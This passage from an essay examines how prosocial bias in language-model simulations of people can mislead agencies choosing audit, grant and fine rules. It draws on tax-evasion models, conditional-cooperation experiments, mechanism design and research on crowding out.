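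Critics have also suggested that such models ignore the task and predict a person's next choice from the previous ones, which can work because people often repeat themselves. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing what participants saw, and the feedback they received, with generic placeholders. The models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. This is good evidence that they use the content of an experiment, at least when the experiment resembles those in the training data.

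### Persona prompts

Telling a model to be selfish is much easier than retraining it, and it can bring average behavior closer to the human level, as it did for giving in Zhang and colleagues' dictator game. But instructions like this don't always work. The models that cooperated in all 50 rounds of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's game did so even though their prompt called them rational agents and told them to maximize their own payoff.

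Shapira and colleagues tried selfish, fair-minded, emotional, naive and expert personas in the bargaining and negotiation games, but none closed the gap between base and post-trained models. With the selfish persona, the base model was still better in 100 of 106 comparisons. This is probably because a persona changes how generous a player is overall but not how the player responds to events. For example, a real player might accept fair offers but turn down even a decent one after being insulted. A selfish persona might match that player's average acceptance rate and still accept or reject the wrong offers.

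Telling a model facts about a person doesn't help much either. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the prompts, and the effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The effect was just as small in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. Such details could still make a simulated population's overall answers more realistic.

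Measured preferences may be more useful than demographic facts. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real participants' results from a questionnaire that measures how much people value others' gains compared with their own. The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game and taking 75% of a growing pot. For example, the first player can take $30 and leave $10. If the first player passes, the second can take $60 and leave $20.

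Including people's real preferences in the prompt reduced the average error by 25% in a version where both players get nothing if nobody takes the money, and by 36% in a version that ends with an equal split. The models were mostly less likely to take the money when the prompt described a more generous person, as they should be. Even with this information, six of the eight models were further from human behavior in the first version than a player who chose at random.

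Training a model to play different personalities hasn't produced a clear improvement either. Krabbe and Shi (*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, 2026) fine-tuned two small models on forum posts and dialogues labeled with Myers-Briggs personality types. Other language models then judged the simulated dialogues, trying to identify each speaker's personality. The judges found the fine-tuned models' personalities no easier to identify than the original models', but they often disagreed, so the result is uncertain. The test also measured only whether a personality was recognizable, not whether the model made the same choices as a real person.

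### Richer context

Some errors arise because the model misinterprets the situation. For example, given a notice that staff will check every payslip, a model might infer that the agency has had a lot of fraud or that the claimant is under suspicion, while a real claimant might see only a rule. The simulation would then mix the effect of the checks with that of the invented background.

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, try to make models behave more like people in two steps. They describe the design of the experiment explicitly, so that the model has less to infer, and then guide its reasoning about the decision. They tested four models on a shopping task and two more complex experiments, in which participants had to work out what others knew or would do. A full description was enough for the shopping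 task, but the other two experiments also required guided reasoning. Models that were better at reasoning needed less guidance but still needed the full description.

An agency testing a new rule has no human results to compare with, so it will struggle to know which prompt to use. The choice can matter a great deal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o in six versions of a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. With the original instructions, the model cooperated at least 86% of the time in all three recorded decisions. With a prompt refined by a computer program, cooperation fell to between 0% and 8% in one of those decisions and was at least 90% in the other two.

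Human data from a related task can help researchers choose a prompt. *General Social Agents* (2025) starts from a set of candidate prompts, some based on theories of how people make decisions. A program finds the combination that best reproduces human choices in one game, and the researchers then check it against human choices in another. They applied this to the 11-to-20 request game described earlier, then predicted behavior in four new games before recruiting people to play them. The theory-based prompts reduced the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with the unmodified model. Prompts not based on theory failed the check, and in the new games they often did no better than the unmodified model, or did worse.

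All four new games were variations on the old one with different ranges of numbers. Deciding whether to lie on a benefit form is much less like a number game, so prompts chosen this way might not predict it. To use the method for the hardship grant, the agency would need data on how real people responded to a similar scheme.

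## When does a too cooperative test population lead to the wrong rule?

No known remedy makes simulated people reliably realistic, so an agency needs to know which errors it can tolerate. Prosocial bias does harm only if it leads the agency to choose the wrong rule or to budget for money it never receives. The examples below use invented numbers, but their assumptions about people come from an economic model of tax evasion and from experiments on conditional cooperation.

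### Audits

Suppose everyone in a country owes $1,000 in tax. An audit costs the tax agency $100 and always uncovers evasion, and a caught evader pays the $1,000 plus a fine of $1,000. Some people pay whether or not anyone checks. The others are risk-neutral, meaning that they do whatever costs them least on average. If the agency audits a random share $p$ of taxpayers, evasion is worthwhile as long as

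$$2000\,p < 1000, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At an audit rate of one half, evading costs as much on average as paying. If everyone therefore pays, the agency collects $1,000 per person, spends $50 per person on audits and keeps $950. Without audits, it collects $1,000 from each honest person and nothing from the rest, so auditing leaves the agency with more money only if fewer than 95% of people would pay without it.

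This threshold is the same at lower audit rates. As long as the audit rate is below one half, evaders keep evading, and each audit of an evader brings in $2,000. If fewer than 5% of people evade, the average audit brings in less than its $100 cost. If more than 5% evade, it brings in more, so the agency should keep adding audits until the rate reaches one half.

| Honest in simulation | Honest in reality | Agency's choice | Best choice | Loss per person |
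|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70% | No audits | Audit half | $250 |
| 70% | 98% | Audit half | No audits | $30 |
| 90% | 70% | Audit half | Audit half | None |
| 100% | 96% | No audits | No audits | None, but $40 less than budgeted |

If 90% of people are honest in the simulation and 70% in reality, the simulation overestimates honesty by 20 percentage points but still leads to the right choice, because both figures are below 95%. The revenue forecast is also correct, since everyone pays under the audits. If the figures are 100% and 96%, the error is only 4 points and the choice is again right, but a country with a million taxpayers would collect $40 million less than forecast.

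When the agency chooses wrongly, its loss depends on how far the real share of honest people is from 95%. If 96% are honest in the simulation and 94% in reality, skipping audits loses only $10 per person. Wrongly skipping audits can lose up to $950 per person, whereas needless audits lose at most $50, because the honest share can't exceed 100%.

This asymmetry exists because audits are cheap here. If an audit cost $1,500, it would pay only if fewer than 25% of people were honest. Needless audits could then lose up to $750 per person, and needless trust at most $250. An agency with expensive checks should therefore worry more about simulated people who are too selfish, such as the reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found to be free riders. The calculation leaves out any harm that distrustful rules do to honest people.

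### The Allingham and Sandmo model

The audit example is a simplified version of a model that Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, compares hiding income to buying a risky asset. Declared income has a certain cost, while hidden income costs nothing if the agency misses it and more than the normal tax if the agency finds it. For a person who earns $W$, faces a tax rate $t$ and hides an amount $e$, income after tax is

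$$(1-t)W + te \quad \text{if the agency misses it,}$$

$$(1-t)W - (\theta - t)e \quad \text{if the agency finds it.}$$

Here $\theta$ is the penalty rate, which includes the tax itself, and $p$ is the probability of detection. Hiding at least some income is worthwhile if the tax rate $t$ is greater than $p\theta$. A person's dislike of risk affects how much they hide, but not whether they hide anything. When the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, as in the audit example, hiding some income is again worthwhile if $p$ is below one half.

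Real audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone cheats. Sandmo offers several reasons why they don't. Employers report wages to the tax agency, so most employees would almost certainly be caught if they hid income. People may also greatly overestimate how often the agency audits. And many have a conscience, which Sandmo adds to the model as a further deterrent to hiding income.

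An agency may audit too few people if simulated taxpayers feel guiltier about evasion than real ones do. Suppose that evading a $1,000 tax makes simulated taxpayers feel as bad as losing $800. At an audit rate of 10%, evaders also lose an average of $200 in tax and fines, so evading is no better for them than paying. The agency concludes that a 10% audit rate is enough and expects to keep $990 per person after audit costs. If real taxpayers' guilt is only as bad as losing $200, they all evade at that rate, and the agency keeps $190. With the 40% audit rate needed to make them pay, it would have kept $960.

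Beliefs about the audit rate can cause the opposite error. Simulated taxpayers may read in their prompt that the rate is 5%, while real ones have to guess and may guess 20%. The simulated taxpayers could then evade more than real ones, even if both groups felt equally obliged to pay.

### A missing minority

In the audit example nobody reacts to anybody else, so the agency only needs to know what share of people are honest. With shared contributions, what one person gives can depend on what others gave. Suppose a residents' association wants to raise as much as it can over ten months and is choosing between voluntary contributions and a compulsory fee of $30 a month. Each household can give up to $100 a month. Conditional cooperators give $50 in the first month and then match the previous month's average across all households.

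If every household is a conditional cooperator, the average stays at $50. If one in four is a free rider, the average starts at $37.50, and every month it falls to three-quarters of what it was the month before. As a share of the $100, the average in month $n$ is

$$a_n = 0.375 \times 0.75^{\,n-1},$$

which is about 0.03 in the tenth month. The table compares these residents with three test populations. The compulsory fee would raise $300 per household over the ten months.

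| Population | First month | Tenth month | Ten-month total | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents: one in four a free rider, the rest start at $50 | $37.50 | $2.82 | $142 | Fee |
| Simulated: no free riders, all start at $50 | $50 | $50 | $500 | Voluntary |
| Simulated: no free riders, all start at $37.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 | $375 | Voluntary |
| Simulated: one in four a free rider, the rest start at $60 | $45 | $3.38 | $170 | Fee |

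Leaving out a minority of free riders can matter more than getting the average contribution wrong. When all the simulated residents start at $37.50, they match the real first-month average exactly, but the association chooses the wrong rule because there are no free riders among them. When free riders are included and the others start at $60, the simulated residents are too generous, but the association still chooses the right rule.

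Free riders are a sizeable minority of real people. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich how many of 20 tokens they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Half were conditional cooperators, and about 30% were free riders who entered zero every time. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations in total, and found much the same pattern.

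Downes and colleagues asked their simulated agents similar questions, and between 92% and 100% of the agents, depending on the model, were the same cooperative type. Free riding was impossible in their game, but an association that used such a population would be in the same position as the one that saw a steady $50.

The example exaggerates how much of the decline is due to free riders. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students answer these questions and play ten rounds of a public goods game. They then simulated the game on a computer, without language models, to work out why contributions fell. Contributions stayed at the initial 8 tokens when every simulated player fully matched what they expected others to give, but fell much as they had in the real game when the players followed the students' own answers.

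The researchers also had all players follow the average of the students' answers, which was to give 0.956 tokens plus 42.5% of what the others gave. Contributions still fell about as fast, except toward the end. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions decline mainly because most conditional cooperators give somewhat less than the others do, and that free riders only speed this up. But the average includes the free riders' zeros, so it doesn't show how fast contributions would fall without them.

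A test population can fail to show the decline in cooperation either because it has no free riders or because its cooperators match one another too closely, and neither fault is visible in the first round.

Whether a minority changes how a group behaves also depends on the rules. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that a few selfish people can make a whole group uncooperative if their behavior gives the majority a reason to imitate them. A few cooperative people can have the opposite effect if they make cooperation worthwhile for the selfish. Suppose littering on a street stays rare because three residents confront anyone who does it. A simulated population without those three could lead a city to pay for street wardens it doesn't need.

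### Searching for the best rule

So far the agency has compared only two or three options. A computer can try thousands of rules on a simulated population and return the one with the highest score, as the planner in the LLM Economist does with tax schedules. Such a search favors the rules that depend most on goodwill, because simulated people who are too cooperative raise those rules' scores the most.

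Suppose an agency compares three rules. Each has a basic score that it would get if nobody cooperated, plus extra points in proportion to the share of people who cooperate. Everyone cooperates in the simulation, but only half do in reality.

| Rule | Basic score | Extra points if everyone cooperates | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor system | 22 | 76 | 98 | 60 |
| Spot checks | 67 | 26 | 93 | 80 |
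| Full checks | 84 | 4 | 88 | 86 |

The simulation ranks the rules in exactly the wrong order. If $w$ is the number of extra points and $g$ is the share of people who cooperate, the simulation overstates a rule's score by

$$w\,(g_{\text{simulated}} - g_{\text{real}}).$$

The bias $w$ is 38 points for the honor system and 2 points for full checks. The more rules the agency tries, the more likely it is to find one with a very large $w$. Deducting 20 points from every score to allow for the bias would lower the forecasts, but the honor system would still come first. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly explains that statistical corrections can fix an inflated estimate of a policy's value but can't help to find a better policy.

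The option with the highest score tends to do worse in practice than its score predicted, even without prosocial bias. *Optimizer's curse*, an online explainer, gives an example from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate of their value is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 100 such options, it would average about 2.5. An agency can reduce this random error by simulating more people, but that doesn't reduce prosocial bias, because the additional people come from the same model.

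Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They examined programs that use past data to assign refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. Earlier studies had estimated that such programs raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem in which no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how each refugee would have fared in another city, still produced estimated gains of around 60%.

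Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, all but two used this method. The criticism doesn't mean that assigning refugees this way fails, because one of the original research teams later established gains with a method that doesn't need a predictive model.

Bastani and colleagues also show that the false gains can persist despite the usual safeguards, including an accurate model and separate data for choosing and evaluating a policy. A tester who picks a rule on one batch of simulated people and confirms it on a fresh batch relies on a similar safeguard. If both batches are too honest, the honor system will look best in both tests.

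Their warning mainly concerns policies that treat people differently according to their characteristics. In a trial that gives each of a few options to randomly chosen real people, the average result for each option is unbiased, and standard methods can correct for the bias from picking the best one. A silicon sample doesn't have that advantage, however simple the rule, because its outcomes are simulated.

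### People who learn to exploit a rule

A simulation can be accurate when a rule starts and still lead to the wrong choice of rule. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 claims for the hardship grant are false in the first year, as the simulation predicted, and that the number doubles every year as word spreads. In the third year, 80 are false and the light scheme costs $21,000 per 1,000 claims, rising to $37,000 in the fourth year. The strict scheme costs $20,000. A test in which each simulated claimant applies only once can't detect this increase.

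Research on tax design has a similar gap. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) calls the standard studies "naive simplifications of the real world" because they leave out the clever, evolving ways people avoid complying. Letting simulated people play more rounds may not fill this gap. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* and listed several things that language models simulate poorly, including learning over repeated interactions and the long-term effects of policies.

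People also copy each other. *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes* (Chica, Hernández and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent-based model of firms that either declare their value-added tax correctly or don't, fitted to tax data from the Canary Islands. The firms can imitate their trading partners. Because the buyer and the seller both report each sale, a firm that cheats alone creates a mismatch that may lead to an audit. For some amounts of hidden tax, a firm therefore does best by doing the same as its partners, whether they cheat or not.

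When the best choice depends on what others do, a small error about how many people cheat at first can become a large error about how many end up cheating. Suppose that cheating becomes the better choice once more than 20% of a firm's partners cheat. If 10% of simulated firms cheat at first, imitation will tend to make them all honest, but if 30% of real firms cheat at first, it will tend to make them all cheat.

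### Rules that attract abusers

Testers usually choose the simulated population before they test the rule, but a rule can change who applies. Suppose the agency simulates its 1,000 existing claimants perfectly, including the 20 who would make false claims. Once the light scheme opens, 100 people who had never thought of applying hear that nobody checks and send in false claims. The agency now has 1,100 claims, including 120 false ones, and pays $29,500. The strict scheme would have cost $20,000, because it gives these people no reason to apply.

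To prevent the mistake, the agency would have had to simulate people who weren't claimants yet. A more realistic model or a better persona prompt would not have helped, because every simulated claimant already behaved exactly like its real counterpart.

A tax can likewise change who is in a position to cheat. Sandmo points out that the basic model of tax evasion treats the decision to evade separately from other decisions, such as which occupation to enter. If employers report wages but nobody checks the income of the self-employed, self-employment becomes more attractive, especially to people who don't mind cheating. A silicon sample with occupations from last year's census would miss people who then switch to self-employment.

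### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that data gathered under one policy can be a poor guide to the effects of another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. Suppose a tax agency has audited half of all taxpayers for years, and everyone pays the $1,000 they owe. An official mistakes this for honesty and abolishes the audits to save $50 per person. If only 70% of people would pay without audits, net revenue falls from $950 to $700 per person.

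Training data can introduce the same mistake into a simulation. Most people who write about their taxes live under a system that already checks them. A model trained on their writing could simulate taxpayers who keep paying after the checks are gone.

Simulated people can respond to a rule that has never existed, which gives them an advantage over historical data. *Position* (2026), a paper about forecasting AI's effects on jobs, argues that estimates from past data depend on the institutions of the time, while researchers can place simulated agents in a hypothetical future and observe how they behave. The paper also warns that this behavior may reflect the model's biases. A simulated taxpayer who reads that audits have ended can change its behavior, but perhaps not as a real taxpayer would.

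The Lucas critique is about how people respond to new rules, and in the LLM Economist those responses come from Llama and the utility formula. Karten and colleagues write that the voting variant mitigates the critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Voting does let the rules respond to the workers, but it doesn't change where the workers' responses come from.

Small changes may not cause this problem. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) reports other economists' argument that past data remain a valid guide if a change is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it. If the agency cut its audit rate from 50% to 45%, evasion would become slightly profitable, but taxpayers who don't know the rate might go on paying for years. If the agency ended all audits, they would learn about it from the news.

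## Should rules be designed as if everyone were selfish?

Designing rules as if everyone were selfish makes sense only up to a point. If a rule works even when everyone is selfish, prosocial bias in the simulated people can't make it fail, and some rules achieve this with few drawbacks. But checks and fines can weaken people's reasons for behaving well, so a rule built for selfish people sometimes increases the behavior it was meant to stop.

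### Hume's maxim

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, defends a maxim of political writers that when designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about his private interest. The constitution should then make it in his interest to serve the public. Otherwise, Hume argues, citizens can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which he considers no protection at all.

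Hume calls the maxim that everyone must be supposed a knave true in politics but "false in fact", and explains the difference by how people behave in groups. Concern for their honor restrains most people, but members of a party can count on its approval for anything that helps the party, so they learn to ignore their opponents' complaints. Voting adds to the problem, because if self-interest sways 51 of 100 senators, the senate acts as if all 100 were selfish.

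A rule that satisfies the maxim doesn't depend on predicting how well people will behave. In the earlier audit example, auditing half of all taxpayers leaves the agency with $950 per person whether 70% or 98% of them would have paid anyway, although the audits may be unnecessary.

*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) rejects the maxim but describes another argument for it: harm can grow faster than the number of offenders. Suppose illegal wells cause $100,000 of damage to a region's water supply if 10% of farmers drill them, and $400,000 if 20% do. If the share is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, it averages 10%, but the damage averages $200,000. A region that planned for a 10% share would expect only half the average damage.

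### Rules that remove the gain from lying

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. One of its main results, the revelation principle, is that under some conditions a designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which people report their private information directly and do best by telling the truth (*Designing Simple Mechanisms*, 2024).

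Suppose a city auctions a market stall, and a bidder who values it at $100 does best by bidding $70. The city could instead ask the bidder what the stall is worth to them and, if they say $100, enter a bid of $70 for them. The result is the same, but the bidder no longer has a reason to hide how much they value the stall.

The best-known example of a strategy-proof rule is the second-price auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the profit of the bidder who values the stall at $100.

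| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding $80 | Profit from bidding $100 | Profit from bidding $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| $130 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If an item is worth $100 to a bidder and the winner pays the highest rival bid, bidding $100 is never worse than bidding any other amount. The bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price. Bidding more than $100 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is above $100, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding less changes the result only when the highest rival bid is below $100, and then the bidder misses a profit. The same reasoning applies whatever the item is worth. If winners paid their own bids, bidding $100 could never make a profit, so the bidder would have to guess how far below $100 to bid.

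The auction doesn't need honest bidders, because lying gains them nothing. Such strategy-proof rules aren't always available. The hardship grant's strict scheme is strategy-proof only because staff check every claim, and no rewording of the form can make the light scheme strategy-proof. Voting is even harder to make strategy-proof. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, cites a theorem that if voters may have any preferences over three or more options, the only strategy-proof voting rules that don't involve chance are essentially dictatorships.

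Strategy-proofness also protects only against bidders who act alone. If the rival who would have bid $90 agrees to stay away, the winner pays less and the two can share the savings. The seller can cheat too by inventing a rival bid of $99.

### Rules that people can understand

People may not realize that they can't gain by misreporting their preferences under a strategy-proof rule. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) therefore proposes a stricter standard. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if each person has a plan such that, at any point where they might first depart from it, the best result they could get by departing is no better than the worst they could get by following it.

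An auction in which the price rises until only one bidder remains passes the test. The bidder who values the stall at $100 should stay until the price reaches $100. Quitting at $60 would earn nothing, and staying until $100 might win the stall for less than $100 with no risk of a loss. Staying above $100 can bring only a loss or nothing.

The sealed-bid version fails because a bid of $120 might win the stall for $70, a profit of $30, while a truthful bid of $100 might lose and earn nothing. Bidding $100 is still best, but the bidder has to compare the bids case by case, as in the table, to see this.

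Li ran an experiment in which groups of four university students divided up four cash prizes. In one version, students ranked the prizes, and a computer went through the group in order, giving each student the highest-ranked prize that was left. Ranking the prizes by value is always best, but 36% of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had done that. When students instead took turns picking from the remaining prizes, the rate was only 7%. Li later repeated the comparison as a single game with prizes twelve times as large, and the rates were 40% and 8%, so the mistakes weren't due to low stakes.

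A simulation could miss such mistakes, because a language model may have read the proof that truthful bidding is best. Simpler rules would help, but they aren't always possible. Li proves that one well-known method of exchanging goods without money has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more people.

### Planning for a range of behavior

A designer who can't remove the gain from lying can use robust mechanism design, which means choosing a rule that does reasonably well across many possible beliefs or behaviors. Carroll explains that in the traditional approach, the designer assigns a probability to everything uncertain and picks the rule with the best average result. In robust design, the designer leaves out some of those probabilities and often judges a rule by its worst result.

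Suppose the welfare agency knows only that between 20 and 120 of every 1,000 claims will be false. It now has a third option, checking a random half of the claims. The table gives the cost per 1,000 claims. "Regret" is how much more a scheme costs than the cheapest scheme for the same number of false claims.

| Scheme | Cost with 20 false claims | Cost with 120 false claims | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
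| Light | $9,000 | $29,000 | $9,000 |
| Check half | $14,500 | $24,500 | $5,500 |
| Strict | $20,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 |

An agency that wants the lowest worst-case cost should choose the strict scheme, which never costs more than $20,000. One that wants to limit its regret should check half the claims. Economists use both criteria.

The answer also depends on the range of false-claim rates the agency considers possible. If it were sure that no more than 60 claims per 1,000 would be false, the light scheme would cost at most $17,000 and would be better on both criteria. Robust design therefore still requires a forecast of honesty, but a rough range is enough.

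Some robust rules work even if the designer can't list everything people might do. Carroll shows this for contracts that pay a fixed share of what someone produces. Suppose a city pays a contractor 25% of any energy savings, and knows one method that would save $100,000 and cost the contractor $5,000 in effort, leaving the contractor with $20,000. The contractor may know other methods, but will use one only if it leaves at least as much. The contractor's pay must therefore average at least $20,000, so the savings must average at least $80,000, and the city keeps an average of at least $60,000. A flat fee guarantees the city no savings, because the contractor could collect it and do no work.

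This kind of guarantee is valuable when a simulation may have left out the actions that matter, as the LLM Economist left out cash payments. But it depends on the city being able to measure the savings, so it fails if the contractor can fake them.

A rule can be robust to people's beliefs without being strategy-proof. Carroll describes an example, based on work by Bergemann and Morris, in which one person picks a pair of options and another chooses between them. The first person's best pick depends on what they expect the second to want, so no single pick is always best. But whatever the first person expects, the second chooses an option the planner finds acceptable.

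### When fines backfire

The main objection to Hume's maxim is that rules can change people's motives. The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers charged parents 10 shekels (just under $3) for being more than ten minutes late.

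Before the fine, these centers had an average of 8 late pick-ups a week. The average rose to 16 while the fine was in force and was 19 in the four weeks after the centers abolished it. In the four centers that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9 and then to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The other doesn't depend on kindness: the contract didn't specify what would happen to late parents, who may have feared something worse than a fine. Suppose being late is worth $5 to a parent who sees a 5% chance that the center will expel the child, which would cost the parent $200. The expected cost is $10, so the parent comes on time. If the parent then concludes from the fine that $3 is the worst that can happen, being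 late becomes worthwhile.

The data can't show which explanation is right. If the selfish explanation is right, the result doesn't count against Hume's maxim, because a designer who understood what parents feared could have predicted the result without assuming any virtue.

Frey and colleagues argue more broadly that a constitution for knaves can "crowd out" civic virtue. People who feel controlled may stop relying on their sense of duty, and people whose honesty goes unrecognized may see less point in being honest. They cite tax data from Switzerland's 26 cantons. In cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that people hid was 7.7 percentage points below average, after adjusting for audit rates, fines and other factors. But this is only a correlation, and it concerns citizens' say in government more than the strictness of tax checks. A strict system can also be a response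 to widespread cheating rather than its cause.

Experiments provide stronger evidence. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) reviewed 41 of them to test separability, the assumption that an incentive doesn't change how much people care about doing right. The assumption often failed, usually because incentives weakened moral motives, though in a few cases they strengthened them.

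Bowles describes an experiment in which villagers in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living played a game. Each decided how much to take from a shared resource. In the first eight rounds, they took less than pure self-interest would suggest but more than was best for the group. Members of some groups could then talk to each other, and they took less. Other groups faced inspections, with fines too low to make restraint profitable. These groups held back at first, but by the last three rounds their choices were almost entirely selfish.

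Incentives can also affect behavior after they end. In another experiment in the same review, people who had played a public goods game with an effective incentive contributed 26% less once the incentive was removed than people who had never had one. A trial that stops when the policy does would miss this effect.

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) extended the review to 50 experiments and again found that crowding out was more common than its opposite, "crowding in". They also give an anecdote from Boston, where the fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Firefighters' sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year, apparently because the new system angered them. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that well-designed fines can avoid crowding out moral motives and sometimes strengthen them, for example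 when members of a group pay to fine its free riders.

Moderate enforcement may be the riskiest. Bohnet and Frey found in a laboratory experiment that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. If claimants behave the same way, checking half of all grant claims might produce more cheating than either of the other schemes, and the regret calculation above would be wrong.

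### Evidence that fines can work

Later survey experiments did not reproduce the Haifa result. Participants read about a day-care center or an income tax and reported how they would behave. Fines made them less likely to say they would be late or cheat, and they showed little sign of losing their moral motives. When the fines ended, participants returned to their original answers.

However, people may not foresee that paying a fine would ease their guilt. Simulated people have the same limitation, because a model also predicts a response from a description of the fine. Even a simulation that matched these surveys perfectly could fail to predict what happened in Haifa.

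Real fines have also worked. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centers in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by its cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

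Any of these differences might explain why the fine worked in Asnières and backfired in Haifa. Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups. Kranton (2019) reads Bowles's book *The Moral Economy* as recommending policies that combine incentives with moral appeals, and the town's approach resembles these.

Rules that trust people can also damage their morals. Bowles points out that if the selfish can exploit the civic-minded, fewer people are likely to copy the civic-minded. A hardship grant paid without checking claims might therefore make claimants less honest if they see their neighbors profit from lying.

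### Rules that need a few honest people

A designer can also assume that some people are honest without knowing who or how many. In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2011) define a partially honest person as someone who tells the truth when lying would bring no better outcome, though such a person may still lie for a small gain.

Suppose three farmers share a well and all know that it is running low. The water board will ration water if at least two of them report this. If all three say the well is full, no farmer can change the outcome alone, so selfish farmers have no reason to stop lying. But a partially honest farmer would tell the truth, having nothing to gain by lying. The three would then no longer all tell the same lie, and the board would have a sign that something is wrong.

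The board would need further rules to turn that sign into the right decision. Dutta and Sen prove that such rules exist for a wide range of goals if there are at least three people and one of them is partially honest, even if the planner doesn't know which one. This condition requires far less honesty than most real people show. In the experiments that Abeler and colleagues reviewed, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

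But these results don't justify the light grant scheme. A partially honest claimant would lie for $200. Claimants also don't know each other's incomes, whereas all three farmers know the state of the well.

Hume's own account of British politics also relies on a few honest people. The House of Commons controlled the money and could have taken over the whole government. In Hume's view, the crown prevented this by giving offices to members, but it also needed the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

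Another compromise is to begin with light checks and tighten them only for people who break the rules. Suppose the hardship grant becomes a monthly payment of $200 and the same 1,000 people claim it for a year. Staff check a random 10% of claimants each month, and anyone they catch cheating faces a check every month from then on. If the same people try to cheat every month, the number who have not yet been caught after $n$ months is

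$$120 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

when 120 cheat at first. After a year, about 34 remain. The table shows the total cost for the year, at the same cost per claim as before.

| Scheme | 20 people cheat | 120 people cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Light | $108,000 | $348,000 |
| Strict | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Light, then strict for anyone caught | $105,000 | $241,000 |

In both cases, the escalating scheme costs about the same as the cheaper of the other two, so the agency hardly needs to know how many people cheat. Honest claimants have to show their papers only about once every ten months. But this advantage depends on the same people returning. With a grant that people claim only once, the agency would learn who cheats too late to use the information. The example also assumes that people who hear about the low check rate don't start cheating.

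### Why a harsh simulation is not a safe one

An agency might try to satisfy Hume's maxim by telling its simulated people to be selfish. If a rule still works in that test, the agency has some evidence that the rule doesn't rely on goodwill. But a simulated population that is too selfish can also lead to the wrong choice, such as paying for the strict grant scheme when few real claimants cheat. The water board might reject a rule that needs just one partially honest farmer because its simulation has none.

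Simulating both a kind population and a harsh one gives the agency a range to plan for, but it doesn't show whether a rule changes people's motives. Suppose 20 of 100 real parents come late. After a fine is introduced, 6 of them start coming on time, but 14 punctual parents now feel free to pay and come late, so the number rises to 28. In a simulation where the fine affects only the cost of being late, those 14 would keep coming on time. The number of late parents might fall from 10 to 4 in a kind population and from 50 to 44 in a harsh one, so the agency would wrongly conclude from either simulation that the fine works.

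A language model could simulate a change in motives, because mentioning a fine may affect how it plays a parent. But the change might not be realistic. When Bin Tareaf added punishment, some models contributed less, which looks like crowding out, whereas people contribute more under that rule. A model might also reproduce the Haifa result because the study is well known.

An agency should therefore rely on a simulated change in motives only if the same model and prompts have correctly predicted how real people responded to similar rules. For a fine on late parents, a good test would include less famous cases, some where a fine backfired and some where it worked.

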